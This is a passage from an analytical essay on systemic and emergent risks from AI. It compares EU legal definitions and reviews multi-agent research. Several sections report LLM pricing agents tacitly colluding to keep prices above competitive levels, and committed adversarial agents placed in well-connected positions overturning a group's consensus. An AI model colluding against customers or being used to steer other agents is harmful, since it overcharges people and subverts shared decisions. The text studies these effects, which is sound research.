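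The European Commission's *Recital 110* is closer to the financial sense of systemic risk. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties on their own. Recital 110 refers to the risk that an event leads to "a chain reaction" affecting up to an entire city, community or field of activity. It also mentions "the effects of interaction and tool use". The examples that follow are controlling physical systems and interfering with critical infrastructure, so the drafters may have been thinking of a model interacting with equipment rather than several agents responding to one another.

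### The Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), also makes companies assess systemic risks, but without defining the term. As Hacker and colleagues explain, it applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess four kinds of risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
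- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic debate, elections and public security; and
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical or mental well-being.

They have to consider how the design of the service contributes, including the recommender systems that choose what each user sees.

The DSA has no equivalent of the AI Act's "most advanced" condition, so a platform keeps its duties for as long as it has enough users, however old its technology is. The DSA also does not require an effect on the Union market, although both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate that market. Under the DSA, harm spreads from user to user on a single platform, whereas under the AI Act it spreads from a model to the products that other firms build on it.

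Hacker and colleagues conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The DSA does cover discrimination more clearly. It also comes closer to the interaction-based sense in one respect, because a recommender system and its users can form a feedback loop in which users click on what they are shown and the system then shows them more of it. But the risks it lists do not have to involve feedback, and other scholars criticise the list for leaving too much open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. The DSA also does not specify whether the system at risk is the recommender system, the whole platform or public debate.

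The AI Act and the DSA both apply when a very large platform builds an AI model into its service. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent. A model generated the images and a platform spread them, so an assessment of either one alone would miss part of the harm. If a very large platform has met its DSA duties, the AI Act presumes that it has also met the corresponding AI Act duties for the built-in model, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this presumption only if the platform assesses how the model and the platform change each other's risks.

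### Systemic risk in AI safety research

The 2026 International AI Safety Report separates systemic risks from malicious use and malfunctions. A systemic risk in this sense can arise without an attacker or a faulty product. For example, every accounting firm might adopt an AI assistant that does the work of junior accountants accurately. Each assistant works as intended, but graduates cannot find first jobs, and ten years later the profession is short of experienced people.

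The first edition, published in 2025, listed more kinds of systemic risk than the 2026 edition. They included environmental damage, threats to privacy, and market concentration that creates single points of failure. The last describes the shared-model case well, so the 2025 edition places that case more clearly under "systemic" than the 2026 edition does.

The accounting example fits Bengio and colleagues' definition of systemic risk, but it fits the AI Act's only if the harm to employment is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. That could be true if only those models were good enough to replace the junior staff.

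*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) is the widest survey of academic usage. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents and selected 86, from which they drew 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of those risks. The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harm to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. Uuk and colleagues report the risks found in the literature without judging whether they are plausible.

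"A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI" adopts the AI Act's definition and acknowledges that it differs from the one in finance. However, the paper's working definition covers any large-scale threat to entire societies or economies, without the Act's condition that the risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Restoring that condition would probably shrink several of the paper's 13 categories. Environmental damage, for instance, also comes from the millions of ordinary uses of older models.

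The searches covered "catastrophic risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact" as well as "systemic risk", so a paper could contribute a category without using the word "systemic". The 13 categories are therefore a useful catalogue of the large harms discussed in academic papers, but they are not evidence that academics agree on what makes a harm systemic.

This literature discusses interaction between AI systems but does not give it a separate category. Uuk and colleagues summarise one work's warning about an economy in which companies run largely by AI compete electronically, beyond human control. They also observe that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. The Code, by contrast, treats speed as a feature that makes a risk more likely to be systemic.

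### A broader definition and the case for a threshold

Hacker and colleagues propose judging systemic risk by four criteria instead of by a model's capabilities: the scale and scope of the damage, whether there is collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, whether the harm may be irreversible, and whether complex connections let it spread unpredictably. For example, a chatbot's false answers are a systemic risk if they erode public trust in information generally, but a false accusation against one man is not, even if it harms him severely.

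They also distinguish four levels at which such risks arise:

- **Single model:** many organisations adopt one model, so its errors appear everywhere at once.
- **Multiple models:** several models fail in similar or connected ways, for instance because they learned from the same data.
- **Model and platform:** a platform amplifies what a model produces, as X did with Grok.
- **Model and institution:** a police force, government or bank builds a model into its decisions, and the model's flaws become part of how the institution works.

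This framework handles the shared-model case much better than the AI Act does, and the pricing agents fit its multiple-model level. The attack on the hospitals fits less well, because the single-model level concerns failures of a widely adopted model, and the attacker's model has not failed and need not be widely used.

| Account | Single-model case | Shared-model case | Interaction case |
|---|---|---|---|
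| AI Act | Systemic | Not systemic if the error is no worse in advanced models | Probably not systemic, because simpler programs can also keep prices high |
| Digital Services Act | Outside its scope | Outside its scope, because lenders are not platforms | Only a very large marketplace has duties, and overcharging is not plainly on the list |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use | Fits "single points of failure" in the 2025 edition | Fits the general idea if the effect on society is large |
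| Hacker and colleagues | Large in scale, but fits none of the four levels well | Systemic | Systemic if the harm is large enough |

A weakness of the proposal is that Hacker and colleagues do not say how much damage is "large enough". They also do not say whether a risk has to meet all four criteria. They test the framework on discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and conclude that all three can be systemic. A harder test would have included a large harm that the framework excludes.

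A capability threshold is easier to apply because a developer can add up the computation used in training and test a model's hacking skills before releasing it. At that stage, the developer cannot know how many lenders will rely on the model or which agents it will interact with in a market. Hacker and colleagues accept that a clear threshold can be good policy because it spares small firms, gives developers certainty and directs enforcement towards the most likely sources of danger.

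They object to building the threshold into the definition of systemic risk. They would define systemic risk by its effects and state separately which models have duties under Article 55, using computation, test scores, release date or the size of the developer. This answers most of the argument from clarity, because the clear part of the current law, the figure of 10²⁵ operations, could remain as a rule about who has duties. The phrase "most advanced" is unclear, especially if progress slows and many models perform about equally well.

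A broader definition would still face what Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call the "convergence problem", which Hacker and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. Different disciplines can legitimately model systemic risk in incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between the results. An economist might judge the 100 lenders by how far credit shrinks, a lawyer by whether they refused loans unfairly, and an engineer by the model's error rate. All three could be right by the standards of their own fields and still disagree about whether the risk is systemic.

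This problem affects the four criteria more than it affects a count of operations, because people can disagree for years about what makes a harm collective. It does not rule out a broader definition. The EU chose a definition of systemic risk for its Systemic Risk Board even though financial scholars had never agreed on one. Because people disagree, the choice is partly political, and legislators should make it openly. If they separated the definition from the duties, they could recognise the lenders' shared model as a systemic risk and leave it to financial supervisors, without placing Article 55 duties on its developer.

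## Harms that arise between AI systems

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, by Paul Darius, Thomas Hoppe and Andrei Aleksandrov of the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, is the most detailed attempt so far to develop the idea of emergent systemic risk. They call a system's behaviour emergent if it arises from the interaction of the system's components and nobody can deduce or explain it from the behaviour of the individual components. They define a systemic risk as the risk of an event that significantly impairs a system of people and technology, or a large part of it, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods.

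In these definitions, "emergent" describes how a harm comes about and "systemic" describes how much damage it does. The attack on the hospitals would be systemic but not emergent. The pricing agents' overcharging would be emergent, but systemic only if it affected a large enough part of the economy. The study does not specify how large.

### Fromm's four types

Darius and colleagues sort emergent behaviour with a classification by Jochen Fromm, which depends mainly on feedback between a whole and its parts.

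| Fromm's type | Feedback | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: simple | None from the whole to the parts | A watch showing the time; waves on water |
| II: weak | From the whole back to the parts | Language models that train on web pages written by earlier models |
| III: multiple | Many feedback loops at once | Echo chambers on a social network |
| IV: strong | Entirely new systems on several levels | Life and culture |

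Fromm and Bedau use "weak emergence" differently. A falling market in which sales trigger further sales has feedback, so it is weakly emergent in Fromm's sense (his type II). But if a one-line formula gives the total fall, the fall is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

Type I includes ordinary faults. When a part of a watch breaks, Darius and colleagues count the result as an unintended emergent effect. This fits poorly with their definition, because a watchmaker can explain the failure from the broken part alone. They exclude type I as irrelevant to interacting agents, and type IV as out of scope, so the problem has little effect on their analysis. However, anyone who used the whole classification for a risk register would have to list every software bug as emergent.

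They divide type II into a stable form, in which reinforcing and inhibiting feedback balance, and an unstable form, in which only one kind operates. They consider the unstable form more likely to cause harm, but a stable system can also cause harm, as the pricing agents show.

### Two scenarios and a list of risk factors

The first of the study's two scenarios is a smart electricity grid in which AI agents run household appliances, pool electricity from many homes, help balance the national network and trade across borders. Darius and colleagues describe four patterns that might follow: trading agents herd, agents tacitly collude, different kinds of agents react in ways that make the market chaotic, and agents develop their own ways of communicating.

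Herding can occur without malice or malfunction. Suppose a million homes each have an agent that waits for the cheapest hour to switch on a 2-kilowatt appliance. Each agent saves its household money, but together they add 2 gigawatts of demand at the same moment. Darius and colleagues chose this example because a grid failure could cut off power to a whole region, whereas a market crash mainly costs money.

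In the second scenario, agents act for welfare authorities and for citizens. One agent misjudges a claimant, other agents adopt its rating, and the claimant faces the same suspicion everywhere. The agents would have created a social ranking that no official designed and that citizens would find hard to contest.

Both scenarios describe how a harm could arise but don't estimate how often it would. The grid scenario also assumes AI agents at every level of the network, but human operators still run the control centres today. Darius and colleagues supplement the scenarios with published experiments. In one, agents built on 15 different models had to share a resource they could use up, and the best model's survival rate was below 54%.

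Darius and colleagues regard Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) as the closest earlier study. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a group of agents can fail: the agents want the same thing but do not coordinate, they come into conflict, or they collude against other people's interests. They also list seven risk factors:

- agents have different information;
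- the network that connects agents spreads or magnifies changes;
- competition or training selects for undesirable behaviour;
- feedback makes the system unstable;
- agents cannot trust one another or make binding commitments;
- a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack;
- several agents together create security weaknesses that one agent would not.

This list is more practical than Fromm's types because an inspector can look for the conditions before anything has gone wrong. However, any of them can be present in a tiny system, whereas Darius and colleagues put more weight on consequences for society as a whole. Experiments are needed to establish that groups of agents behave differently from their members, because neither classification can do so.

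### A group bias that single agents do not show

In the "naming game", pairs of players try to choose the same name without consulting each other. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment in which groups of 24 language-model agents played this game. The program picked two agents at random, and each agent chose a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a group.

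The experimenters ran the game with three versions of Meta's Llama and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given ten letters to choose from, groups of each model settled on one, and all but the oldest model did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also agreed on a letter.

Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, the experimenters reduced the choice to Q and M. With an empty memory, none of the four models showed a statistically significant preference. Llama 3.1, for instance, chose M 50.8% of the time. By an agent's third interaction, this had risen to 56.3%, and the groups went on to favour M.

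The bias came from how agents reacted to their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q in only 45% of cases, whereas an unbiased agent would have returned to its first choice equally often after either history.

Each agent already responded unevenly to certain histories, but the standard test could not reveal this because it was run with an empty memory. Interaction produced the histories that triggered the uneven responses, so it is slightly misleading to say that the bias exists only in the group.

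Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, gave single models every possible memory of past interactions and recorded how likely each answer was. With two possible words and a memory of up to five interactions, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories, because each interaction has four possible outcomes. They then used the recorded probabilities to simulate large groups, and the results closely matched those of live models.

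In experiments with four models and 11 pairs of words, mostly using groups of 24 agents, interaction between agents could strengthen a preference, create one or reverse it. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When groups of GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest groups reported and every run in the largest.

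This is close to a textbook case of weak emergence. Facts about single agents fix the group's choice, but someone has to run the simulation to find out what it is. For very large groups, though, Flint and colleagues found something nearer to a short cut. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with memory *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the chance that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. Then

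d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term removes agents whose memory changes, and the double sum adds those whose memory becomes *k*. Solving these equations predicts which word a very large group will adopt without following any individual agent. In a group of 24, chance events early on can still decide the outcome, so the equations are not enough to predict it.

### Luck, networks and committed minorities

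A group of agents can agree on an answer without having a bias towards it or reasoning their way to it. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) describes a model in which each agent holds a probability for every possible name. A speaker picks one name at random according to its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities towards that name. The listener may then repeat the name to another agent, so an arbitrary early choice can spread through the whole group. If speakers could pass on their full probabilities instead, a group that began perfectly undecided would stay undecided.

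The model predicts that chance determines the outcome in small groups and that weak biases determine it in large ones. Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o fit this prediction. When groups of eight agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", their choice varied from run to run, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". A tester who ran a small group only once could easily mistake a chance result for a bias.

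The pattern of contacts between agents also affects how quickly they agree. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on different networks, using responses previously extracted from four models. Agreement took up to 12 times as long on sparse networks, but in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word usually won on every network.

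When simulated GPT-4o agents could all meet one another, groups of 5,000 or more always settled on "she" over "he". When 100,000 of them had only four neighbours each, they always settled on "he". The agents were identical in both cases, but connecting them differently changed the outcome. The outcome therefore fails Wimsatt's first condition for being a mere sum of the parts, which is that rearranging the parts leaves it unchanged.

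The same research is relevant to security. Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always promoted a rival name, to groups that had already agreed on one. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the name. Passaro and colleagues found that the share also depended on where these agents were in the network. On their most unequal network, it was typically 3% when committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections.

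An attacker who could choose where to place its agents would need far fewer of them than a test with random placement suggests. This result comes from simulations of a two-word game. Real agents communicate about more than that, as did the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Are the group effects real?

Barrie and Törnberg argue that the models may simply recognise the naming game from their training data and reproduce its known result. They also object that the rules make agreement trivial, because an agent naturally repeats a name that has just worked.

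Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that repeating a successful name helps one pair but can hinder a group. If different pairs succeed with different names and all keep using them, the group never agrees. When asked, every model they tested also answered as if it had a single partner. Training data might contain the fact that such games end in agreement, but that would not explain why small minorities can overturn an agreement or why some Llama groups abandon one without outside pressure.

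The reply is more convincing about the collective bias than about agreement itself. A model that recognised the game would still have no reason to favour M over Q, but recognising the game could make agents more willing to adapt to each other.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) poses a much broader challenge. It audits 576 simulations in which language models imitate human societies. In its September 2026 version, six recent models correctly identified the experiment's purpose in 65% of cases. The models also classified about half of the instructions as steering agents towards a particular result, although their classifications agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers.

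The auditors repeated five experiments under stricter conditions. In one of the original experiments, agents were instructed to show confirmation bias when they encountered fake news. Without that instruction, the share who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, in 61% of cases, groups of three agents formed the stable patterns of friends and enemies that social theory predicts, but this fell to 34% when agents had to infer relationships from conversation. One effect persisted under the stricter conditions, with a few agents in growing social networks still collecting far more friends than the rest.

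The audit examines whether simulated societies resemble human ones, a claim Flint Ashery and colleagues do not make. A risk analyst also has less reason to discount behaviour that comes from instructions, because real agents have instructions too. But if the instructions alone produce the behaviour, testing one agent will reveal it, and there is no need to attribute it to interaction.

### Pricing agents in the laboratory

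*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) provides the best-known experimental evidence that harm can arise from interactions between AI systems. In the experiment, two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and nothing in them suggested collusion.

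The experimenters tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version stressed profit, and the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Under the paper's demand formula, the competitive price works out to 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92. Agents told about undercutting charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about 15% above the competitive price. Agents given the profit-focused instructions charged more, and their combined profits were close to a monopolist's.

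Two further findings suggest that the agents were reacting to each other, whereas high prices alone could mean that they were bad at competing. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the response faded over several periods. The experimenters also restarted runs from an early point, after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, so concern about retaliation can raise prices. However, the agents mentioned price wars in fewer than 1% of the sentences in their plans.

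Fish and colleagues report that the result also holds with the newer GPT-5.2, with random changes in demand and with products of unequal quality. In other experiments from 2026, it weakened or disappeared under some conditions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that matched agents priced 22% above the competitive level, compared with 10% for agents that differed in patience and 7% for agents with unequal access to data. Adding competing agents broke up the collusion, as did pitting language models against a simpler learning algorithm. Using models of different sizes did not, because the sellers settled into the roles of leader and follower.

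In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Most standard learning algorithms eventually charge close to cost in this market, although some take millions of periods to do so. Language-model agents that set a new price every period, after reading a full record of their rivals' prices, kept prices high. Agents that read a summary every 25 periods, and replied with a probability for each possible price, moved towards the competitive level when they played each other.

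The difference came from how the experimenters connected the model to the market. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine this set-up as well as the model and its instructions. One older algorithm, which favours options whose value is still uncertain, also kept prices near the maximum when it played against a copy of itself.

Together, the experiments show that agents can keep prices up without instructions to collude. Variety among sellers may reduce the harm but not remove it, since a 7% overcharge remains.

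### Similar errors without interaction

Language models can also fail together without affecting one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public collections of test results and a job application screening task. In one collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

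Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. A hundred lenders that bought models from several suppliers might therefore still be exposed to the same errors.

When models make the same errors, the effect on individuals can be severe. Suppose ten employers each use a model that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰) if the errors are independent, but one in five if they are identical.

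Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that employers can make worse choices overall when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. This resembles the regulator's dilemma because sharing the algorithm makes each employer more accurate but reduces variety across the group.

Common exposure also complicates experiments on groups. Most of the naming-game groups consisted of copies of one model, so the agents shared the same uneven responses to memory before interacting. They needed to interact to reach agreement, because agents with empty memories split evenly between Q and M, but the direction of the bias came from this shared disposition. A group of different models might have less shared bias to amplify.

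### The interaction contrast

To measure how much harm comes from combining two agents, a tester can run four versions of the same experiment: with both agents, with only agent A, with only agent B, and with neither. A simple substitute, such as a seller with a fixed competitive price, takes the place of any missing agent. If R is the share of runs that end in harm, the interaction contrast is

R(AB) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither).

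Suppose the harm rates are 12% with both agents, 2% with either one alone and 1% with neither. Each agent adds 1 percentage point to the background rate, so two agents that did not interact should produce about 3%. The contrast is 12 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 9 percentage points, which is the harm that the background rate and the agents' separate effects do not explain.

The number of runs matters when the rates are low. With 1,000 runs of each version, the standard error of this contrast is about 1.2 points, so 9 points is clear evidence. With 100 runs of each, it is about 3.9 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 points.

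The result also depends on the scale. Each agent doubles the background rate, so the expected rate for the pair is 4% on the ratio scale and 3% on the additive scale. The observed 12% exceeds both, but an observed rate of 4% would have shown an interaction of 1 percentage point on the additive scale and none on the ratio scale. For rare harms, the additive scale is usually easier to defend because it nearly matches what happens when two independent causes can each produce the harm. It also gives the number of extra victims directly.

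A positive contrast does not prove that the agents affected each other. Suppose two lenders each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the harm is both failing in the same year. If they use the same flawed model and always fail together, the chance of this harm is 1%. If either or both switch to an unrelated model, it is 0.01%. The contrast is 1 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.99 percentage points, even though neither lender affected the other.

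The tester therefore needs another control that cuts the link between the agents and leaves everything else unchanged. For pricing agents, this could mean showing each agent a recording of a rival's prices from a different run. The recorded prices look realistic, but they cannot change in retaliation. If the agents' prices stay just as high, something other than retaliation is sustaining them.

### Synergy

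Some harms cannot be found by examining one agent at a time. Suppose two hospital agents each independently record doses in milligrams or micrograms, with equal probability. A patient receives the wrong dose whenever the agents use different units.

| First agent | Second agent | Wrong dose? |
|---|---|---|
| Milligrams | Milligrams | No |
| Milligrams | Micrograms | Yes |
| Micrograms | Milligrams | Yes |
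| Micrograms | Micrograms | No |

An inspector who knows only one agent's unit, whichever agent it is, still faces a 50% chance of a wrong dose, so neither unit alone gives any information about the outcome. Knowing both units reveals whether the dose is wrong. This provides one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", and information theorists call the information that only the combination provides *synergy*.

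The opposite of synergy is redundancy. If two lenders always fail together, either one's failure reveals the other's, and looking at both adds nothing. For two agents *X*₁ and *X*₂ and an outcome *Y*, the information divides into four parts:

I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic.

The tester can measure the total information and the information that each agent carries alone. These measurements give three equations for four unknown parts, so the tester also has to choose one of the several definitions of redundancy that researchers have proposed.

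*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* explains that Rosas and colleagues identify causal emergence with cases in which synergy dominates. Their practical test takes a system-level quantity *V* and asks whether its present value predicts its future better than the parts do separately:

Ψ = I(*V* now; *V* later) − Σⱼ I(*X*ⱼ now; *V* later).

If Ψ is positive, the system passes. A negative value settles nothing, because the sum counts redundant information several times.

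This limitation matters for the pricing agents. Suppose that two sellers always charge the same price, which is high in half of the markets and low in the other half, and never changes. The average price predicts its own future perfectly, which provides one bit of information, but each seller's price provides the same bit. Ψ subtracts the sellers' two bits from the average's one, giving 1 − 2 = −1. The test would therefore miss the effect even if the sellers were holding prices up entirely through the threat of retaliation, because successful coordination makes their prices match. A tester could detect the effect by running the sellers separately.

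In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied measures of this kind to groups of language models. Each agent guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not exchange messages and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Riedl compared three conditions: plain agents, agents with different personas, and agents with personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

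The plain groups showed strong synergy over time but little coordination between agents. Personas gave the agents stable differences, and the added instruction led them to complement one another in pursuing the target. Comparison with groups that could not coordinate suggested that the results were not due to chance.

Riedl's findings show that changing the instructions can alter how a group works as a whole. They also show that a high synergy score does not measure danger. The plain groups had strong synergy without organising themselves well, and the best-organised groups were cooperating on a harmless task.

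### When the whole has clearer causes than the parts

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi instead compare a detailed description of a system with a coarse-grained one. They set the system to each of its possible states equally often and calculate how much one can infer about the chosen state from the next one. This measure, effective information, is high when each state reliably leads to its own distinct successor.

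Suppose that a market has four price levels. From any of the three lower levels, the price moves at random to one of those three. From the highest level, it stays where it is. If every starting level is equally likely, so is every level at the next step, and four equally likely levels carry two bits. From this we subtract the uncertainty about the next step, which is log₂3 bits for three of the four starting levels and zero for the fourth:

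2 − (3/4) log₂3 ≈ 0.81 bits.

A coarser description of the same market includes only whether the price is "low" or "high". A low price always stays low and a high price always stays high, so the effective information is 1 bit. This description leaves out detail but captures cause and effect better, so the market shows causal emergence by Hoel and colleagues' standard.

The detail is noise, since moving the price from one low level to another makes no lasting difference, while moving it from low to high does. This distinction could help a regulator decide where to intervene, but it does not show whether interaction between sellers created the pattern, because a single seller following the same rule would get the same score.

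### The choice of system-level variable

All these measures depend on how the analyst chooses to describe the whole, and a different choice can reverse the result. If the analyst of the four-level market groups the two lowest levels together and the two highest together, the market stays in its current group with probability 2/3 and moves to the other with probability 1/3. The effective information drops to about 0.08 bits, far below the 0.81 bits of the detailed description, so the same market no longer shows evidence of emergence.

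*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* concludes that a claim of emergence is always relative to a particular way of simplifying the system and a particular property. In one of its examples, merging 450 points of a network into nine communities improves three measures of how well connected the network is. In another network of the same size, the same reduction makes all three worse. With polygons, a single simplification can improve one measure of symmetry and worsen another.

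One response is to search for the best description instead of picking one by hand. The four-level market has only 15 possible groupings of levels, and comparing them all would identify the division into low and high. But the best grouping for one property may not be the best for another, and several may tie. The number of groupings also grows quickly, reaching 115,975 for ten price levels, and with noisy data some will look good by chance. The analyst should therefore check the selected grouping on data not used in the search.

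In most cases, risk analysts do better to let the harm determine which variable they study. Customers pay the average price, so an analyst of overcharging has reason to study that price but not an arbitrary grouping of price levels. The analyst still has some choices to make, such as whether harm begins at 5% or 10% above the competitive level, but can report both.

Bedau accepted that weak emergence is relative to a choice of levels, but this does not make the results merely subjective. Many ordinary measurements also depend on a choice. The unemployment rate, for example, depends on who counts as looking for work, but once a statistical office has fixed the definition, anyone can check the figure.

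The interaction contrast leaves the tester the least room for choice, since it needs a definition of harm but no grouping of states. However, the tester needs access to the agents to run them separately and together. A regulator who has only a market's past prices cannot do this and has to rely on measures such as synergy. The regulator should then choose and publish the variable before examining the data.

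## Telling emergent harms from unanticipated ones

A harm is unanticipated if a particular person or organisation did not expect it at a particular time. Many people treat surprise as part of what "emergent" means, which would make every emergent harm unanticipated. If surprise is not part of the meaning, a harm that arises from interaction can be emergent even when people know exactly how it will arise. The interaction contrast measures how much harm comes from combining agents, and its value does not depend on whether anyone expected the harm.

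### A test based on surprise

The most careful case for surprise comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers build simulated creatures and robots and watch what they do. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complained that colleagues labelled striking results "emergent" and then stopped looking for the cause. They proposed a test with three conditions:

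1. **Design:** a designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language.
2. **Observation:** an observer who fully understands the design describes the behaviour of the whole in another language.
3. **Surprise:** the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

Langton's ant is an example of emergent behaviour. The ant walks on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. On a blank grid, the ant wanders in apparent disorder for about 10,000 steps and then starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends in one direction. The rules cover only colours and turns, and someone who knows them would still not expect the highway.

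A wall-following robot does not meet the surprise condition for emergence. Its designer gave it two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, and called the result emergent because neither behaviour involves keeping a fixed distance from a wall. Ronald and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the two behaviours can easily work out what the robot will do. The surprise condition therefore excludes many ordinary machines that do something their parts do not.

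The observation condition is just as important. The observer already knows how the parts work, so the surprise cannot come from ignorance of them. How hard the observer finds it to connect the two descriptions matters far more than a moment's astonishment.

In *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001), Ronald and Sipper later applied the test to engineering. Conventional engineers aim for "unsurprise", because they can predict from theory how the product will behave. "Surprising surprise" catches them completely off guard. "Unsurprising surprise" lies between the two, when engineers cannot fully explain why a product works but expect it to work, within limits they have measured.

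Those limits can be wrong. Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, imagine a town that buys a face scanner built on a neural network. It recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at city hall. The engineer discovers that the lighting is different, but cannot explain the failure in terms of neurons and connections, and can only retrain the network on site.

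Ronald and Sipper recommend that a company review its testing much more strictly before it launches a product that the test identifies as emergent. Surprise is a sensible trigger for that review because an engineer who cannot derive a product's behaviour from its design has to rely on tests.

### The second time it happens

The test has the awkward consequence that a system can stop counting as emergent without changing. Simulated birds that follow three simple steering rules form lifelike flocks, and in 1987 this was a clear case of emergence. Ronald and colleagues, who proposed the test, concede that the flocks may no longer pass it, because the technique has become routine in computer graphics.

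Ferris, in *Emergence as a Subject of Research, Research Methods, and Engineering Knowledge and Practice* (2017), considers this a reason to reject any definition based on surprise. Suppose an engineer assembles a system and finds an unexpected property. The property is emergent under such a definition. If the engineer builds a second system and sees the same property, it is not emergent, because the engineer should have expected it. Ferris calls this a "creeping boundary".

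He says a useful definition must always cover the same range of cases and must not depend on whether the result is good or bad. The second requirement matters because people disagree about what is good. For example, sellers welcome the high prices that their customers resent, although the agents and the market are the same for both.

Ferris defines emergent characteristics as those that arise from assembling elements into a system and that nobody observes in any element viewed alone. This definition meets both requirements but is very broad. Even the total weight of a lorry arguably qualifies, since no single part weighs that much. Wimsatt's account would exclude it, because the weight meets his conditions for a mere sum of the parts.

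The word "observed" also makes whether a harm counts as emergent depend on which tests people have run. For example, the bias of the naming-game groups was "observed" in a single agent only if somebody tested that agent with memories of earlier rounds. It would be safer to consider what an element does under every condition it could meet.

Shalizi, in the online notebook *Emergent Properties*, makes a similar point about properties that people "could not predict". If predicting means foreseeing, then emergence depends on what people happened to notice first, because scientists usually observe a large-scale phenomenon before they invent a theory of its parts. If predicting means deducing, nobody can establish that a property is emergent, only that attempts to deduce it have failed so far.

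A boundary that shifts as people learn what to expect would cause trouble in regulation. Suppose a law required sellers to compensate customers for emergent overcharging. Customers in the first market where pricing agents kept prices high would receive money, but those in a second, identical market would receive nothing because by then everyone would know what such agents do.

### A gap that lasts

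A defender of the surprise test can reply that Ferris's objection applies only to momentary surprise. Ronald and Sipper are more interested in a lasting gap between the two descriptions. The engineer who cannot explain the scanner's first failure probably cannot explain the second either, so both would count as emergent.

This makes the boundary move more slowly but does not fix it. Ronald and Sipper say that a process's emergence subsides as experience, perhaps over years, makes it better understood. If the defender insists on a gap that no amount of experience would close, the test depends on a fact about the system and no longer on surprise. That is close to Bedau's requirement that the outcome can be derived only by simulation. An observer who has run the same simulation a thousand times is not surprised by the result but still has no shorter way to derive it.

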